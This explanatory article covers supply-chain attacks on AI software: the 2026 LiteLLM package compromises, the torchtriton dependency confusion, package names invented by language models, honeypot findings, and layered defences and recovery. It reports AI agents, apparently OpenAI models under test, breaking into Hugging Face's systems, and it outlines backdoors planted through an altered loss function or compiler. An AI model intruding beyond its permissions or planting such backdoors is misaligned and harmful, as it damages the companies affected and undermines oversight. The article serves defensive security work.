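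A programming mistake exposed the attack. The attackers' startup code launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on. At 10:58 a code editor on a FutureSearch engineer's laptop loaded a plugin that depended on LiteLLM and accepted any version of it. FutureSearch (2026) counted about 11,000 processes before the engineer forced a restart at 11:09. The engineer then used Claude Code to find the cause, and the company alerted PyPI and the public. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the GitHub discussion of the problem, and someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the discussion.

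PyPI quarantined both versions, which stops anyone from downloading them, but the sources disagree about how long they had been available. Dholakia and Jaffer say about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first report arriving 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI runs the site, so its figure is probably right. A company that installed LiteLLM at 12:30, for example, could wrongly conclude from the shorter figures that it was safe. Dholakia and Jaffer themselves advise checking everything installed up to 16:00.

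### Counting downloads, credentials and companies

Using PyPI's public logs, FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in the 46 minutes it examined. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period. The two counts are consistent, at about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute respectively. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, so PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of installations were taking the newest version available. These figures don't measure the number of victims, since one build server can download the same package many times.

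FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency to see which would have accepted a malicious version.

| Condition on LiteLLM's version | Packages | Accepted 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A maximum, but above 1.82 | 383 | Yes |
| A maximum that excluded 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

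The first three rows make up 88% of the total. The analysis covers only direct dependencies, so it leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package.

Much larger claims appeared in August. CloudSEK had obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured, and matched them to more than 2,500 organisations. *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026), in The Hacker News, reports CloudSEK's statement that the files were stolen data and logs, and warns that the totals are not a count of victims. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) analysed a 153-gigabyte archive with almost the same number of files. It linked 118,829 records of build-server runs to 2,488 company domains, and attributed the records to the malicious LiteLLM.

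SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations in its records appeared before 24 March, and no malicious version of LiteLLM existed before then. The earliest entry comes eighteen minutes after TeamPCP published the corrupted Trivy. Only the other 103 organisations, about 5%, could have entered the data through LiteLLM alone, though some of the 2,085 may have installed both. Most of the breach that headlines attributed to LiteLLM therefore came through Trivy.

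SOCRadar counted 1,001 organisations that exposed login tokens, 321 that exposed keys to Amazon's cloud and 157 that exposed OpenAI keys. Totals of stolen secrets are less useful, because a single log can contain thousands. One organisation has 3,459 secrets in six files. Evidence of harm is firmer in a few cases. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from the campaign, and the European Union's computer emergency team linked the Trivy stage to the theft of about 92 gigabytes from a European Commission cloud account.

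### Whether the attackers wanted AI software

CloudSEK says that TeamPCP never targeted LiteLLM directly and reached it because LiteLLM happened to run Trivy. But in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs calls the pattern deliberate, because the group kept choosing tools that run close to valuable credentials, first security scanners and then a gateway.

These positions are more similar than they sound, since Raj also explains the attack as an attempt to get credentials. Datadog Security Labs records that the group's next victim on PyPI, three days later, was Telnyx, a package for telephone services. The stolen data also contained far more ordinary tokens than AI keys. Both facts suggest that the group wanted credentials of all kinds. But by 24 March TeamPCP had credentials from many projects and had to choose which to use. Either LiteLLM's enormous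 number of downloads or the provider keys that every gateway stores would be enough to explain the choice. No published evidence settles which mattered more.

A second compromise of LiteLLM, on 21 October, gives better evidence that attackers were interested in AI. About four and a half hours after the malware began sending out data, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon keys to see which AI models they could use, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

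### A public package with a private name

An earlier attack on AI developers did not require a stolen token. PyTorch publishes a test version of its framework every night for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022, this nightly build depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own download site and had never registered on PyPI.

On 25 December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name torchtriton, which was also the name of a dependency of PyTorch's nightly build. The command for installing the nightly build told pip to search both PyPI and PyTorch's own package index. Pip gives neither index priority, and it downloaded the malicious package. Security engineers call this kind of attack dependency confusion.

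The maintainers learned of it on 30 December, and in a notice the next day they told anyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux with pip since the 25th to remove it. The stable releases were unaffected. The malicious code collected login keys and up to a thousand files from the user's home folder, but it ran only if a program loaded torchtriton explicitly, which PyTorch did not do by default. An attacker in that position could have attacked the models instead, for example by altering the loss function. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder under the new name on PyPI so nobody else could take it.

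### Names that language models invent

Programmers now ask language models which package to install, and the models sometimes name one that doesn't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under that name, and the next person who gets the same answer may install it.

Bar Lanyado of the company Lasso Security tested this in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024). Models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", though Hugging Face's command-line tool comes in a package called huggingface_hub. Lanyado registered an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The setup steps for a research project from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, included installing the package.

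That example shows that an invented name can spread through ordinary documentation, so many of the 30,000 downloads may have come from people who copied instructions and had never asked a model anything.

Attackers who register package names that models invent need the models to repeat those names. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code, and 19.7% of the packages the code called for did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. Current models may invent fewer names than these older ones, but coding agents increase the risk because they can install a package before a person has read its name.

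### Which remedies would have worked

A company can pin its dependencies in a lock file, which lists every package, direct or indirect, with an exact version and a fingerprint of the file. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its versions, which protected its users in March. The fingerprint is necessary because a version label can be moved to different code, as happened with Trivy. But a pinned program also misses security fixes, including those for the flaws in LiteLLM's own permission checks, until someone updates the lock file. A library's lock file also doesn't protect people who install that library, because their installer reads only the library's looser version requirements.

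PyPI recommends that projects publish through Trusted Publishers. A project registers the build script that may publish it, and PyPI gives that script a short-lived token. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack, since a stolen PyPI token would have been useless. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack. It also signed its container images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop, according to *LiteLLM*, a report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator.

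The October attackers got past all of this. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's investigation. On 27 May staff accidentally put the master key to an internal system in a public repository. They noticed and asked for the exposed keys to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled that one. On 10 October the attackers used it to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and from there the tokens of two engineers. That month LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers started one with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

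LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0. A signature shows which pipeline made a file, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. The version received about 49,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined it, less than two hours after it appeared. Both LiteLLM compromises go back to a leaked credential that its owner knew about but had not fully cancelled, a problem that no installer setting can fix.

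Users can also delay installing new releases. Pip and uv can ignore any release younger than a chosen age, and PyPI suggests three days. Tools that propose updates, such as Dependabot, skip the wait for security fixes. Waiting has few drawbacks, but somebody still has to find the malware during those three days. In March, an engineer found it after their code editor installed the package within minutes of its release. If everyone waited, finding malware would be left to the researchers who scan new uploads.

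| Attack | Pinned versions with fingerprints | Short-lived publishing tokens | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stops it | Probably stops it | Stops it |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stops it | Already in use, and failed | Stops it |
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Stops it if the list predates the impostor | No effect, since the attacker used their own account | Works only until 28 December |
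| An invented name such as huggingface-cli | Pins the wrong package | No effect, for the same reason | Works only for the package's first three days |

Waiting a week before installing would have protected users in the PyTorch case, but few people who want a nightly build will accept one a week old. Telling the installer which site each package must come from is more practical. Checking a package's name against the real project's documentation before first installing it can catch invented names. For coding agents, the photo service could run a private copy of PyPI that holds only packages a person has approved, though programmers would then have to wait for approval of each new package.

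## What attackers have sought, and which defences cover which part

The criminals who corrupted LiteLLM's packages in March 2026 could have changed the answers its users' models gave, but their code collected passwords and keys instead. Other intruders have mostly done the same. A company with a limited budget must therefore decide how much to spend on defending against attacks that researchers have demonstrated but criminals seem to ignore.

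Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff had therefore given low priority to defences against more elaborate attacks. Much research on adversarial examples instead assumes an attacker who calculates how each pixel affects a model's score.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" found no case in the AI Incident Database that relied on adversarial examples or gradients. It also looked at a security company's phishing detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these differed from anything in the detector's training data. In a small set of the others, the phishers had used techniques known for decades.

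This evidence is suggestive but limited. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues conceded, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An attack that made the detector confidently wrong would not have been among the uncertain samples. The AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). However, it collects alleged harms from AI systems, so a theft of keys from a gateway might never appear there.

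### What decoy servers recorded

Decoy servers give a more direct view. They do no real work, so nearly everyone who connects is scanning the internet or looking for something to attack.

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama servers. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked for the server's version or its list of models. More than half of the prompts were simple arithmetic, such as 7 times 8, probably sent to check that a working model was there.

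A small minority went further and tried to install cryptocurrency miners, read files containing cloud passwords, or download models from unknown sites. One campaign put CVE numbers in its model names, including numbers that do not exist, which suggests careless automation.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) ran a single server that imitated many AI services for eight weeks. Of the 24,192 requests it received, 601 carried a program written to steal credentials. All 601 came from three addresses and went to the imitation LiteLLM gateway, through the tool-testing function that real versions have since restricted to administrators. The program looked for about 80 named secrets, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and then for the cloud services where companies store passwords. A longer version that covered more cloud systems appeared three days after the first. Hammouchi and Lenzini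 make no claim about how common such attacks are, since they watched from one place for a short time.

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz on attacks against its own decoys, describes attackers who knew LiteLLM well enough to read its master key from the running program's memory. They also checked which model each gateway was connected to, which would help them decide whether to steal the key or just use the model.

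### Keys, computing time and resale

Stolen access to models has become a business. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports findings by Google and Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls to a victim's models in under eight hours, running up a bill of nearly a million dollars. A resale service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

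Techzine describes an organised campaign in which separate groups found open servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them. The campaign produced 35,000 attack sessions on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026.

Criminals who steal AI keys usually steal other credentials too. Over ten days in November 2026, attackers broke into more than 19,000 servers through a flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. According to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, only 2,989 of the stolen credentials, less than 6%, were for AI services. The attackers used some of these to run the AI agents that found the next victims, so the victims paid for much of the campaign.

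Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three kinds of AI software:

- **A LiteLLM gateway.** The attackers copied the providers' keys from the program's memory and its database, installed a miner, removed rival miners and left themselves a way back in. Microsoft thinks they probably used the tool-testing flaw, and that the flaw in the Starlette library may have let them do so without a valid key.
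- **RAGFlow, which lets a language model search a company's documents.** The attackers changed the program's start-up code so that it sent them every provider key that a user entered. They did not install a miner.
- **Kestra, which runs automated sequences of tasks.** The attackers ran a miner and searched neighbouring containers for passwords.

Attackers have also targeted the data-gathering component. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process uploads. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the intruder was a group of AI agents, which OpenAI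 later identified as its own models under test.

### How quickly attackers move

Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy received its first probes within hours of going online. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, another study of decoys, found attackers exploiting a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. Wiz warns that attackers often work from the fix, which appears in an open-source project's public code before anyone assigns a CVE number.

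Updating software once a month is too slow for this. If flaws become public on random days, they stay open for about 15 days on average, and about five in six stay open for longer than five days. Security updates for anything on the public internet need their own schedule.

Software updates don't fix careless settings. The Hacker News's *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet, and that 294 of them accepted the example administrator key. An attacker could take over any of those 294 without exploiting a software flaw.

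### Whether anyone has changed a model's answers

None of these investigations found an outsider who altered a working model's decisions through its code. The RAGFlow attackers did rewrite part of the application, but they did it to copy keys. MITRE's catalogue rates model poisoning as demonstrated, not as something a real attacker has done.

Elzer and colleagues recorded 27 requests from attackers to set up models with hidden instructions to ask the user for Bitcoin, and 29 attempts to give a new model the name of an official one. On a real server, people who asked for the official model might have got the altered one. These attackers changed the instructions that come with a model, not its weights.

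The clearest public cases involve people who already had access. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention racial politics in South Africa in unrelated replies. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Former colleagues accuse a ByteDance intern of reversing the optimiser during training, which he denies.

Decoys are also a poor test of this question because they have no real users or training data, so nobody could gain by changing their decisions. An attacker who wanted a particular company's moderation model to approve one kind of picture would have no reason to attack an anonymous server.

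### Familiar flaws or a new kind of damage

Christopher Jess of Black Duck called the October flaws in LiteLLM familiar application security failures. The record of real attacks supports his view, since the intruders used missing permission checks, unsafe loading of files, leaked keys and services left open to the internet. Engineers have known how to fix these weaknesses for years, and companies that had done so would have stopped nearly all of the attacks above.

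Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, studied 3,049 flaws in five frameworks and libraries up to January 2023, 2,154 of them in TensorFlow. They could describe the flaws using the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which also supports the view that these flaws are familiar. But they concluded that the flaws are harder to find and fix in deep learning systems than the catalogue would suggest. Their count is broad because they searched records of code changes for words such as "crash", as well as searching for official CVE records.

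Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, argue instead in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers are moving from conventional goals to manipulating what AI systems produce. The real incidents they cite do not show this shift. The malicious models on Hugging Face ran commands on the victim's machine, and the false torchtriton package stole files. They argue more convincingly that someone who has already broken into the software can change a model's answers without the mathematics that Apruzzese and colleagues rarely found in practice.

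Engineers can usually repair an ordinary web application after an attack by fixing the faulty code, restoring the data and replacing the passwords. The best evidence for a new kind of damage, which such repairs do not undo, comes from experiments. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss function left a backdoor that worked on 99% of triggered images, and removing the malicious lines afterwards does not change the weights the model has already learned. With Clifford and colleagues' malicious compiler, even retraining does not help, because the compiler adds the backdoor again.

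The two sides mostly disagree about what to emphasise. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes conventional flaws as entry points for attacks on the model itself, which fits both views. So far attackers have got in by familiar means, and the clean-up would be the unfamiliar part. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor this way, because a good backdoor goes unnoticed, unlike a stolen key, which soon produces a large bill. The photo service should still spend first on passwords, updates and permissions, but it should also keep the cheap records that would let it work out which of its models an intruder could have touched.

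### Isolation with few permissions

Each program should have only the files, keys and connections it needs. The photo decoder, for example, needs no keys or network access, so an intruder who takes it over finds little to steal. This restriction protects all three parts of the system and does not depend on knowing the flaw in advance.

Isolation works less well for a program that needs secrets to do its job, such as a gateway. Blocking outgoing connections can also miss stolen data. The program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured put the stolen keys into its reply to the attacker's request, so the server would not have opened a suspicious connection. A company has to inspect what its servers send back to notice this kind of theft.

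Microsoft recommends giving each team its own gateway key with a spending limit and moving the providers' keys into a separate, managed store. The gateway's limit doesn't stop a thief who has copied a provider's key and calls the provider directly, so the company should set a limit with the provider too. With a cap of $5,000 a day, the victim of the 500,000 calls would have lost about $5,000 instead of nearly $1 million, but its own programs would also have stopped working once it reached the cap.

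### Signed files and records of origin

A publisher signs a model by computing a fingerprint of its files and using a private key to produce a signature that only that key can make. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files have not changed since signing. A record of origin adds a signed statement of which code and data produced the files, on which machine and when. The check is quick, since a computer processing 2 gigabytes a second can fingerprint a 140-gigabyte model in 70 seconds.

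A signature detects a file swapped after signing but does not show that the original was safe. In the second compromise of LiteLLM's packages, on 21 October 2026, the project's own pipeline signed the malicious version. A signature also covers only the files the signer included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) observes that signing and dependency locks rarely cover text such as prompt templates and configuration settings. An attacker can take a harmless model, add altered code and settings around it, and upload the bundle again under a trusted name. The photo service's model, for instance, has a small file that maps its first output to "allow" and its second to "block". Swapping those two words reverses every decision but leaves the signature on the weights valid, so the company should sign the whole folder.

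### Inventories of components

An inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists every library, model and dataset in a system with its version and source. It does not stop attacks, but a company that learns of a flaw in FFmpeg, for example, can use the inventory to look up which of its programs contain FFmpeg, including copies bundled inside another library, instead of searching for days.

Models need the same treatment. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on a database that listed 16,977 public models flagged by January 2026 for malicious code in their files, hidden structural changes that act as backdoors, or threats while they run. It also traces models fine-tuned from these. Some flags may be false alarms, but a company with an inventory of its models can check in minutes whether any of them descends from a flagged one.

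A company with an up-to-date library can still be exposed. Smith and Ingram point out that Keras, a popular framework, added a safe mode for loading models but would still open files in its older, unsafe format. The inventory should therefore record file formats as well as version numbers.

### Re-checked training and tests on the live system

The less tampering a company wants to be able to catch, the more random stretches of training it has to rerun. If it saved its weights at 1,000 points, rerunning 44 random stretches between them takes 4.4% of the original computation. This gives a 99% chance of finding tampering in a tenth of the run, but only a 36% chance of finding it in a hundredth. To catch an altered loss function, the auditor also needs independently written loss code.

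Only tests on the live system check everything from the upload page to the published photo. They catch a moved threshold, a broken decoder or a faulty compiler if the fault affects the test photos, but those photos will almost never contain an attacker's secret trigger. The tests also need someone to maintain them and investigate the alarms.

The table shows what each defence does for each part.

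| Defence | Data-gathering component | Learning component | Decision component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Contains a decoder or crawler that an attacker has taken over | Limits theft, but does not stop altered training code | Limits the damage from a bad tool call, though a gateway still has to use keys |
| Signatures and records of origin | Detect photos or labels altered after signing | Show which code and data produced the weights, but not whether the code was honest | Detect swapped files on disk, but not changes in memory |
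| Inventory | Finds faulty decoders, including bundled copies | Finds affected training libraries and models descended from a bad one | Finds affected servers and gateways |
| Re-checked training | No effect | Detects altered steps if the auditor's code is independent | No effect after training |
| Tests on the live system | Catch many faults in decoding and resizing | Catch lost accuracy, but rarely a backdoor | Catch changed thresholds and missing permission checks |

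### What the photo service would have to rebuild

| What the intruder did | Patch or replace software | Retrain | Recompile | Replace keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took over the decoder and copied photos | Yes | No | No | Any that the decoder could reach |
| Took over the decoder and changed labels | Yes | Yes, after restoring the labels | Yes | Any that the decoder could reach |
| Altered the loss function | Yes | Yes, from weights saved earlier | Yes | Any on the training machines |
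| Altered the compiler | Yes | No | Yes, with a clean compiler | Any on the compiling machine |
| Took over the inference server | Yes | No | No, if a clean signed copy exists | All that the server could reach |

Suppose a malicious photo gives an intruder control of a machine that prepares training data. The company closes the flaw, rebuilds the machine and replaces its keys, which is roughly what Hugging Face did in July. It must then check whether the intruder changed anything. If it stored fingerprints of the photos and labels on another machine, it can compare them with the archive in an afternoon. If they match, and no model has trained on data that passed through the machine in the meantime, the company can keep its models. Without fingerprints, it must recheck the labels by hand or distrust every model it has trained since the break-in.

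An altered loss function takes more work to undo. Suppose the company fine-tunes its model every night, starting from the previous night's weights, and an intruder changes the code on 3 March. If engineers discover the change on 20 March, 17 nights of training have used the bad code, and each night's model has inherited the backdoor from the one before. The company has to correct the code, go back to the weights saved on 2 March and repeat all 17 nights, which takes 34 hours at two hours a night. Further training with the corrected code might weaken the backdoor, but the company couldn't confirm that it was gone without knowing the trigger. If the company can't establish when the code was changed, it may have to start again from a model it trusts.

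An intruder on the inference server usually harms only the copy of the model in use, so the company can install the fix, rebuild the server and reload the signed weights without retraining. Replacing keys before cleaning the compromised software can expose the new keys too. Attackers who broke into RAGFlow captured keys as people typed them in, and their changes to the program could survive a restart.

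Past decisions need checking too. If the intruder controlled the server for three days, about three million photos went through it. A clean server that handles 1,000 photos a second could rescore them all in 50 minutes, and moderators would then look at every photo whose outcome changed.

Investigators may need help reconstructing an attack. Hugging Face used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would normally take days. Commercial models refused the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own machines. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

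### What official guidance asks of developers

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends the institute's general advice on writing secure software. It recommends that developers protect weights and settings against unauthorised changes, for example with fingerprints and signatures. They should check the integrity and origin of any model or dataset they obtain from others, and test it for malicious content before using it. They should also record the libraries and training pipelines behind each model, and decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier one.

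ETSI, a European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in 2025, building on a code of practice from the British government. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Under the standard, developers should keep an inventory of their assets and how they connect, separate the environments where they build and tune models, and publish fingerprints of the model files they release. They should also treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Operators should be able to restore a known good state after an attack.

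Both documents are voluntary and leave much of the technical detail to the developer. A photo service could follow them by keeping a signed folder, a list of components and a dated archive of old weights, none of which requires much computation. The archive is the easiest to neglect, because old weights seem useless until someone has to restore the 2 March version.
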